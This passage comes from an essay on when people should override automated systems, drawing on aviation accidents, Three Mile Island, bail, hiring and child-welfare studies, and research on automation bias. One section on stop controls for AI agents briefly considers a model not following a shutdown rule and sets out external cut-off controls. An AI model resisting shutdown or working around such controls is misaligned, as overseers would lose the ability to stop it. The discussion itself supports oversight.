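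According to the FAA (2020), when that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots used a switch on the controls to bring it back up. Releasing the switch reset the software, so the pilots' override lasted only five seconds before MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, wherever it already was, so repeated pushes could tilt it too far for the pilots to counter by pulling on the column. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports that this cycle occurred 24 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

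After that crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. The order relied on pilots to recognise the problem and act in time. Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. Recorded data show that its crew had also struggled to manage the stabilizer after a sensor failed.

AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that Boeing had left MCAS out of the crew manuals. Maintenance also contributed to the first crash, because a repairer had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor and nobody noticed. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor.

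Boeing's redesign limits what MCAS can do. The software now compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can push the nose down only once each time the angle becomes steep, and it stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA also required that safety after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure.

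Giving people final authority might have saved both aircraft, but the crew at Three Mile Island already had it. Requiring a second, independent reading would have helped in all three cases. At Three Mile Island, the pressure reading conflicted with the crew's belief that the loop was too full, and on the 737 MAX, a reading from a second sensor could have conflicted with the first.

### Limits that pilots can push through

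Many modern airliners also limit what pilots can do, to stop them from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. A hard limit blocks any command beyond it. A soft limit gives warnings and makes the controls heavier, but the pilot can exceed it by pushing or pulling hard enough.

Aviation Today (1999) compares the hard limits on Airbus aircraft with the soft ones on Boeing's 777. An Airbus would not let a pilot exceed 2.5 g, at which the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight. Engineers build in a 50% safety factor, so the structure should survive about 3.8 g. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for a pilots' union, argued that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to use that reserve, because exceeding the limit would do less damage than the crash.

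Supporters of soft limits point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g to regain control, which tore off parts of the tail, but they landed in San Francisco. John Lauber of Airbus replied that an Airbus would have lowered its nose to keep its speed up and avoided the dive. He also warned that an extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and that nobody had the data to teach pilots when to use it. With the stick held fully back, an Airbus automatically holds the best climbing angle and adds thrust, so it loses less height than it would if a pilot flew it by hand.

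Lauber's argument is stronger for ordinary emergencies, in which a frightened pilot is more likely to pull too hard than to judge 3 g correctly, while Rogers's is stronger for emergencies the designers did not foresee. The accident record cannot settle their disagreement. Airbus (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents in the latest generation of aircraft with such protections, but it counts the 777 among them, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways.

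How the limits behave when something breaks may matter more than whether they are hard or soft. Airbus's protections turn off only after certain combinations of failures, while a single bad sensor could make MCAS go wrong. A hard limit is reasonable only if the machine can reliably detect where the limit is. Even then, it covers only the dangers its designers chose. The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg hit the mountain without exceeding any limit that would have stopped it.

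Designers can also combine the two approaches. On several aircraft, the pilot can deliberately turn a protection off with a guarded switch. Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues describe a stick that pushes back as the aircraft nears a limit, so that pilots can feel the protection before it takes over (*Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*).

### When overriding pays

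When a decision has only two possible answers, overriding the machine raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Each wrong override replaces a correct answer with an error, which cancels the gain from an override that corrects one of the machine's errors.

Suppose a machine is 90% accurate on 1,000 cases, so it gets 900 right. A person overrides 100 of its decisions and is right in 40 of them. The pair gains 40 correct answers and loses 60:

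900 + 40 − 60 = 880

Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. The table shows the result for other success rates.

| Right overrides out of 100 | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 40 | 88% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 60 | 92% |

Someone who overrode the machine at random would be right in about 10 of the 100 cases, because the machine is wrong 10% of the time. The person who is right in 40 is four times as good as chance at finding the machine's errors, but still makes the result worse. People can sincerely believe that their overrides are useful partly because they can remember the 40 real mistakes they caught.

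The rule applies to each kind of override as well as to the total. If 60 of 100 overrides are right, the pair gains 20 correct answers. But those 100 might consist of 50 of one kind, of which 45 are right, and 50 of another, of which only 15 are. Blocking the second kind would double the gain to 40. With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, so the person needs to correct more answers than they spoil. Overrides need to be certain to be right only if the pair must never do worse than either member on any set of cases.

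When some errors cost more than others, the threshold moves. Let G be the gain from a right override and L the loss from a wrong one. Overriding pays if the share of overrides that are right is more than

L / (L + G)

If G and L are equal, the threshold is one half. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that wrongly stopping emergency injection is 100 times as harmful as wrongly leaving it on. Stopping the pumps is then worthwhile only if the crew are right more than 100/101 of the time, or about 99%. For starting the pumps by hand when the automatic system has left them off, the gain and the loss swap, so the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The crew should therefore be free to start injection on a suspicion but need strong evidence to stop it.

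Unequal costs can also justify overrides by the person who was right in 40 cases out of 100. If all 100 overrides changed "no fault" to "fault", and a missed fault costs ten times as much as a needless inspection, the 40 correct overrides save 400 units and the 60 wrong ones cost 60. The overrides then lower the total cost, even though accuracy still falls to 88%.

### Judges, hiring managers and child-welfare screeners

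Researchers have studied overrides in several workplaces, but it is often hard to tell whether an override was right. If a judge detains someone whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way round this problem by studying 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being more lenient. Because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, the researchers could use judges who had released nearly everyone at a given level of risk to estimate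 how the defendants detained by other judges would have behaved.

Overrides raised misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than at random. The better judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

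This is strong evidence that the average override did harm, at least by that city's legal standard for bail. It doesn't identify which judges should keep the power to override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. By a rough calculation, it takes about 195 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish a judge who is right in 40% of overrides from one who is right in 50%. The average judge here made about 110, and the outcomes of many were unknown.

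Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a job test at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and 445 managers used it in making 91,000 hires. Introducing the test lengthened new workers' tenure by about 25%. Managers could still make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, and on average they made 22% of the possible exceptions.

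Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate went with stays 6% to 7% shorter. In the firms with output records, there was no sign that these managers were choosing people who worked faster while they stayed.

The evidence is weaker than for the judges. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after green ones turned down offers. They partly addressed this by looking at applicants whom managers passed over and hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than red ones hired ahead of them, but only 4% longer than yellow ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison between managers also doesn't show what share of exceptions were right, so a firm can't use it to decide whether to ban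 exceptions or only limit them.

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a fault fed wrong information into some of the calculations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. The data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the county began using the score.

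When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, screeners sent almost 60% of cases for investigation, compared with about 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. These decisions appear to have been sound, because more than half of the investigations of underestimated cases led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were less good at spotting scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Screeners still sent 57% of the cases marked by mistake for investigation, compared with 66% of all marked cases.

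### Why the results differ

The screeners, by contrast, were correcting faults in the data, which leave evidence that a person can check. The score might be calculated as if a family had no history with the agency, when the records in front of the screener showed several earlier cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could see those records, heard the call and had learned to do the job before the score existed. The judges and hiring managers were mostly trying to improve on a sound prediction about someone's future behaviour, and nothing in the file could show them the prediction was wrong.

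The studies also used different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly asked whether decisions followed the corrected score more closely than the faulty one, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges could beat an algorithm that was working as intended. The screeners might have failed that harder test, so the results are compatible. Together they suggest letting people override a machine when they can point to a wrong or missing input, and being more sceptical when they only disagree with its conclusion.

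The direction of the override matters too. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that parolees reoffended less when parole officers chose stricter supervision than an algorithm recommended. But stricter supervision may reduce reoffending whoever receives it, so this doesn't show that the officers picked the right people.

### Controls on overriding

A designer can allow overrides only under certain conditions. The most useful condition is that the person give a reason somebody can check. The NRC's rule for stopping injection specified the measurement, the margin and the time, so "I judged that the system was full" would not have met it. In a court or an office, a form could require the person to identify the wrong input or the information the machine lacked. A free-text box is less useful, because people can nearly always think of a reason.

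Asking people to confirm an override protects against slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but does little about mistaken beliefs. Frederick thought the system was about to fill completely, so he would presumably have confirmed his decision. A delay, such as the NRC's 20-minute minimum, gives the evidence time to change. But a delay is suitable only where waiting is safe, as it usually was with the pumps running, and not for pilots whose aircraft is diving.

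A second person can block bad overrides but has to be able to tell them from good ones. Of the 100 overrides in the earlier example, 40 were right. If a supervisor approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, 32 right and 24 wrong overrides remain. Overriding the machine then gains eight correct answers instead of losing 20. A supervisor who approves everything adds only delay. At Three Mile Island, asking a colleague might not have helped, because the others in the room were looking at the same misleading gauge. The second person should check different evidence, and the procedure should say whose decision stands if the two give conflicting instructions.

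Some overrides should expire, as under the NRC's rule that crews restart injection if the temperature margin disappeared. A computer could do this automatically, but that can be dangerous. MCAS repeatedly returned to the action its software treated as safe. A machine that cancels an override automatically therefore needs a sensor that does not share the original fault, and limits on how often and how strongly it can act.

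Logging overrides shows whether they are above the break-even rate. The record should contain the machine's decision, the person's decision, the reason given and what happened afterwards. When an override makes the outcome impossible to observe, as detention does, a reviewer can sometimes learn from similar cases that other people decided. In low-stakes work, the organisation can follow the machine in a random sample of disputed cases and compare the results. It can then restrict the kinds of override that do harm. Hoffman and colleagues also mention capping the number of overrides, which would push managers to save them for their strongest cases but might block a good one late in the month.

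Recommendations can also discourage people from overriding. Albright found that lenient recommendations made judges 30% to 40% more likely to make lenient bail decisions in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the decision. Logging and reviewing only overrides would strengthen the incentive to follow the algorithm, so reviewers should also examine cases in which people followed bad advice.

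### A stop control that always works

Stopping a machine differs from other overrides because the person doesn't have to supply a better decision. If stopping is safe and causes little disruption, nobody should have to justify it first. By the cost rule, stopping a machine that might do serious harm can be worthwhile even if most stops turn out to be unnecessary.

Some technology companies now take this position on AI agents. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code for its own models requires them to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it in September 2026. The following month, the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle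 of a task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, 2026). These statements of intent don't show that the controls work.

A rule that the model must accept shutdown works only if the model follows it. A control that works from outside the model, such as cutting off its access to accounts and computers, is stronger. Testers should try this control partway through tasks, such as a money transfer or a database change, because interrupting a task can leave things in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. Designers can reduce this risk by dividing tasks into small steps that somebody can undo.

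The injection pumps at Three Mile Island had a working stop control, and the crew used it. An always-available stop is a good safeguard for an agent that sends emails, because not sending an email rarely harms anyone. Where stopping is dangerous, as with reactor cooling, the stop control needs conditions on its use, like the NRC's.

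## Coordinating several people and machines

Rules about overriding usually deal with one person and one machine. When several people and machines act together, each can behave sensibly and their actions can still cancel out. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany because one crew obeyed an air traffic controller and the other obeyed a collision-avoidance system. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if only the controller or only the system had given instructions.

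### What people need from each other and from machines

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) list four requirements for working jointly. The participants must agree to work together, and anyone who drops out must tell the others. Each must be able to predict what the others will do, and to redirect them when conditions change. They also need common ground, meaning the shared knowledge and assumptions that let them understand short messages.

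In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two properties that designers should build into a machine from the start. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need.

These aims can conflict. Klein and colleagues point out that software that adapts to its operator's habits also becomes harder to predict. Coordination also takes time and attention, so a machine that reports everything it does is hard to work with.

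A shared display does not show who has noticed a change. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large display that everyone could see, but the brigade commander still phoned one of his staff to check whether that person had noticed it. Designers should therefore display the few changes that matter most and also give people a way to confirm that they have seen them.

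All this advice comes from experience and case studies, and Klein and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. The National Academies later described predictability, common ground and the ability to redirect as important for teams of people and machines, but that discussion draws on Klein and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

### The collision at Überlingen

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. It first gives a traffic alert. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilot normally flies by hand. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate, so one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

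A Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet at night. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic alert in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
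| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio; the controller does not take it in |
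| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The controller in Zurich could not see the TCAS instructions because the equipment to send them to the ground automatically was not in use. He depended on a radio call, which came 23 seconds after the advisory. By then he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to an Airbus on another frequency. He had no reason to expect the Boeing to leave its altitude.

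He was also working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Because of maintenance, his screen did not show a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not realise it was missing. A controller in Karlsruhe, who could not direct the aircraft, got a warning about two minutes before the collision. The Zurich controller had not yet seen the danger, and the Karlsruhe controller tried to phone Zurich but could not get through.

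In the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The instructor, who the BFU thinks was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew didn't discuss it further. They could have worked out that the other aircraft was probably being instructed to descend, but they had only seconds, and the controller then repeated his instruction to descend. He also told them the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left.

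The rules were unclear about whether the pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but said elsewhere that pilots must follow its advisories. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had circulated training guidance in 1997 telling pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but its operating procedures left the choice to the pilot's best judgement.

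Each aircraft had lost about 1,100 feet when they met. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, so the controller's instruction would have worked even though it came late. TCAS would probably have worked too, since BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have climbed if the controller had not already told them to descend. Überlingen is an example of the strong form of "worse together", because two safeguards that were each probably good enough that night together produced a collision.

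TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. This condition was meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, so they never met the condition.

### Ranking the controller and TCAS

Two months after the Überlingen collision, ICAO's letter *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) asked countries to make sure that crews followed TCAS even when a controller disagreed. (ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS.) The letter also cites a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 that had raised the same problem. The report on that incident came out 11 days after Überlingen.

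CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* gives the later rule, as it applies in the UK:

- Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.
- They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.
- They must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows.
- Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

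The rule makes each party predictable to the others. It puts TCAS first because the two computers coordinate, while a controller may not know that an advisory exists. A rule that put the controller first would also have prevented this collision, but it would fail whenever the controller had missed the danger, which is when TCAS matters most. The controllers' duty still depends on a radio call, so BFU also recommended sending advisories to their screens automatically.

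### How quickly pilots take over

A resolution advisory is also a handover, because a pilot who has been watching the autopilot must start flying within about five seconds. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to measure how well this handover works in 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories, and that almost a third were still not flown correctly after 12 seconds. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from pilots' and controllers' federations, reports that 34% of aircraft moved in the opposite direction to the advisory.

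The 38% is probably too harsh. A pilot in level flight who gets "descend" should reach 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The standard response is a five-second reaction followed by an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared:

5 + 25 / 8 ≈ 8.1 seconds

A textbook response would therefore narrowly fail a test at eight seconds, so Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for this. The Boeing's captain at Überlingen switched off the autopilot within two seconds but took about 14 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, and the BFU judged that his crew had reacted correctly. Some of the aircraft going the "wrong" way may also have been climbing when the advisory came and not yet have begun to descend.

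Even so, the study is good evidence that a clear rule does not guarantee the right response. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots often failed to comply with corrective "climb" and "descend" advisories, however long the advisories lasted, and that aircraft ended up further apart vertically when pilots did comply. They did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. One remedy is to remove the handover from machine to pilot. Airbus describes a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow an advisory.

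The captain took two seconds to take control and 14 to get the aircraft doing what was needed. Designers should measure the full response, because a test that ends when the person touches the controls leaves out most of the time required. The warning has to come early enough to allow for slow users as well as average ones, and for the machine's own response.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the French investigators, BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds briefly disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode in which the aircraft no longer prevents a stall.

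The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the two copilots at the controls had no explicit division of tasks. The copilot on the right, who was flying, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while his colleague on the left had 4,479.

The crew received warnings that the autopilot and automatic thrust had disconnected, but no explicit message that the airspeed readings disagreed, so they had to work that out from the instruments. The copilot on the left soon noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings and told the pilot flying, who had pulled the nose up, to go back down. The pilot flying kept pulling until the aircraft stalled.

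The automation also kept displaying guidance after it had handed back control. On the A330, the flight director's steering bars disappear when the speed data become invalid and reappear automatically when the data agree again. The bars may have prompted the pilot to keep the nose up, as the title of AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) indicates. However, BEA could explain most of his inputs but not all.

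About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot on the left took control. His colleague took it back almost at once without saying so. Later, both moved their sidesticks at the same time. The two sticks on an A330 are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. The aircraft adds their inputs together unless one pilot presses a button to take priority. In an older cockpit with linked control columns, each would have felt the other pulling.

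AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the pilots never mentioned it. BEA concluded that their failure to understand the situation and the breakdown of their cooperation each made the other worse.

Klein and colleagues had described a similar danger five years earlier. An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it reaches its limit, then leave them with an aircraft they are not ready to fly. The paper calls this a "bumpy transfer of control". It suggests that automation should signal that it is having trouble before it hands back control, but warns that a simple threshold alarm will often sound too early or too late.

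Earlier warning may not have been possible on Flight 447, because the probes iced up quickly. But the aircraft was cruising steadily when the autopilot disconnected, and nothing required a large or rapid movement of the controls. A better handover message would have given the cause (airspeeds disagree), the functions lost (autopilot and stall protection) and a safe holding action (hold pitch and thrust). The automation should also have removed the steering bars until a pilot chose to bring them back. A handover between pilots needs a spoken offer and a spoken acceptance, so that exactly one person is flying.

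### Bringing in a fresh observer

At Three Mile Island, the relief valve had been leaking for more than two hours when, by the usual account, a newly arrived shift supervisor had the block valve closed. Unlike the operators already there, he had not spent the morning explaining away the hot drain pipe. Not every newcomer saw the problem, though. George Kunder had arrived more than an hour and a half earlier and had not solved it, and other managers struggled too.

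Simulator research gives the idea better support. In 1984 Woods reported that experienced nuclear crews handling simulated emergencies caught about half of their own mistakes in carrying out actions, but none of their mistaken diagnoses. Only someone from outside the crew noticed those. This fits what happened at Three Mile Island, where the operators explained each new sign of a leak in a way that left their first diagnosis intact.

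A fresh observer needs enough standing to be heard. The spare copilot in the Tupolev was right about the instruction to climb and raised it twice, but he had no role on the flight, and the others kept descending. An observer also needs time. Air France 447's captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling and the instruments were confusing. He had less than three minutes to make sense of it.

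It is better for the crew to show a newcomer the readings and ask what they suggest before offering an explanation, then compare the two. A supervisor who first hears "the system is overfull" starts with the crew's mistake, and the second check is no longer independent. The supervisor should also have authority to call for a specific test, such as closing the block valve to see whether the pressure recovers. After the accident, the NRC required plants to have a technical adviser available to each shift, partly to provide this kind of second view.

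### Acting before the diagnosis is certain

The emergency procedures at Three Mile Island were organised by event. The crew had to identify the event, such as a leak in the loop or a broken steam pipe, and then follow the instructions for it. They expected a leak to lower the pressurizer level as well as the pressure, so the instructions for a leak did not help them when the level rose.

After the accident, the US nuclear industry rewrote its procedures around symptoms. The crew first check the functions that keep the core safe, such as stopping the reaction, keeping the core covered and removing its heat. If any are failing, the crew try to restore them in a fixed order of priority while looking for the cause. For reactors like the one at Three Mile Island, a central symptom is the loss of the margin between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point, which the NRC's rule for stopping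 injection also uses.

The TCAS rule works the same way, since a pilot can follow "climb" without knowing where the other aircraft is or why it is there. It also makes coordination easier, because people who disagree about the cause can still agree on the next action.

How well such procedures work depends on which symptoms they use. The crew at Three Mile Island were already acting on a symptom, the pressurizer level, but it was the wrong one. A procedure can also prescribe an action that is harmful in a situation nobody considered, as happened at the plant where new instructions to keep injection running proved dangerous. Designers should therefore choose measurements that stay valid across many kinds of fault, and state when the crew should stop following the procedure.

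## Keeping the supervisor attentive and skilled

A good procedure works only if somebody notices the symptom and can carry out the steps. Operators get little practice at either in a plant that mostly runs itself. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why better automation can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same argument to people who supervise AI agents.

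### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about chemical plants and cockpits. The argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The person gets whatever is left, which is mainly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.
2. Taking over requires skill with the controls and knowledge of how the process behaves. Both fade without use.
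3. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing.
4. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens.
5. The person usually has to take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they are out of practice.

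A more reliable machine may require more spending on operator training, because its operators learn less on the job. Bainbridge also feared that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, so the problem would become clear only when those people retired.

If a computer makes decisions because it is faster than a person and can weigh more factors, nobody can check each one as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task. That is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. The argument is more convincing for decisions whose quality shows only later, such as design choices that affect how easy software is to maintain.

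Bainbridge relied on other people's studies and reported no new data. The steps also involve several effects that need different remedies. A break may help a tired supervisor, but it won't help one who has stopped checking because the machine is always right.

### Attention falls during a watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed more targets late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times every half hour it made a double step, and they had to press a key whenever they saw one. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth.

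Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Mackworth's figures support a milder claim, since most of the decline came within the first hour and people still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. Even so, a person who misses a quarter of faults is a poor safeguard to rely on alone. Bainbridge therefore has automatic alarms watch for rare faults, then asks who will notice when an alarm stops working.

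### Steady automation hides its own failures

Complacency means checking a machine less than its actual error rate warrants. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people with no flying experience steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the person then had to correct. Its reliability stayed constant for one group and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the other, with the same average reliability for both.

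People caught about 82% of the faults the machine missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. The average error rate was the same in both cases, so both warranted about the same amount of checking. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the missed faults even with constant reliability. They seem to have given their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it.

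The automatic system in this experiment failed far more often than most real ones, so the 33% doesn't predict how a control-room crew would do. The experiment also counted the failures people caught but didn't track where they looked.

### Following the machine against the evidence

Automation bias means acting on a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine is silent, despite available evidence to the contrary. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both kinds of error with students in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer that announced events and recommended actions, usually correctly.

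When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

These two errors may have different causes. Students who missed an event may never have looked at the gauges, which would be complacency, while those who took the wrong action may have looked but trusted the computer more than the gauges. Both figures cover only the events on which the computer failed, so anyone judging such an aid also has to count the events on which it helped.

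### Less effort with a better AI

People may also decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a simple model of this choice. Suppose a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and a person can be sure of the right answer by making an effort that costs C. If the AI is right with probability p, following it is worth p and checking is worth 1 − C. The person therefore checks only if

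p < 1 − C

Let C be 0.1. When the AI is 85% likely to be right, the person checks and is always right. When it is 92% likely to be right, the person follows it and is right 92% of the time. The better AI has lowered the pair's accuracy from 100% to 92%. This is a sensible choice for the person, who values the effort saved more than the accuracy lost, but an employer who pays for the mistakes might disagree.

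To test this, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75% or 85% of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions.

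Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, but their yes-or-no decisions were not reliably worse than those of recruiters with the weaker AI. The weaker AI led to reliably better results only on a score that also counted how confident the recruiters felt.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Inattention is an odd explanation for the poor result, because a recruiter who paid no attention and accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have scored about 85%. Recruiters lost about ten points by disagreeing with it. The model also assumes that effort guarantees the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

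Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. That seems fair. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people work less hard with a better AI, but it is weak evidence that they make worse decisions and doesn't justify buying a worse AI.

### Does skill fade?

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that after four Polish clinics began using AI in colonoscopy, their doctors found adenomas less often in examinations done without it. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and the AI highlights possible ones. Before the clinics introduced it, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due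 to chance.

Critics, including Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382 when those with AI are included. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to skill. The study did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed too. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period, so either they had become worse at both kinds of examination or something else had changed.

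The study compared periods of only about three months on each side, which is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Doctors who had grown used to a highlighted screen may simply have searched less actively when the highlighting was off. That would still harm patients, but it might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. The study is a good reason to track how well doctors do without the AI, but it doesn't settle whether they lose the skill.

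Some skills also last better than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. Their handling skills were mostly intact, even though many seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. These thinking skills seem to need more practice than handling skills, though Bainbridge expected both to fade.

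### Training at Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island had a different problem, because nobody had taught them the skill they needed. Their training met government standards, but only about 5% of it was on a simulator, and they got little practice in diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

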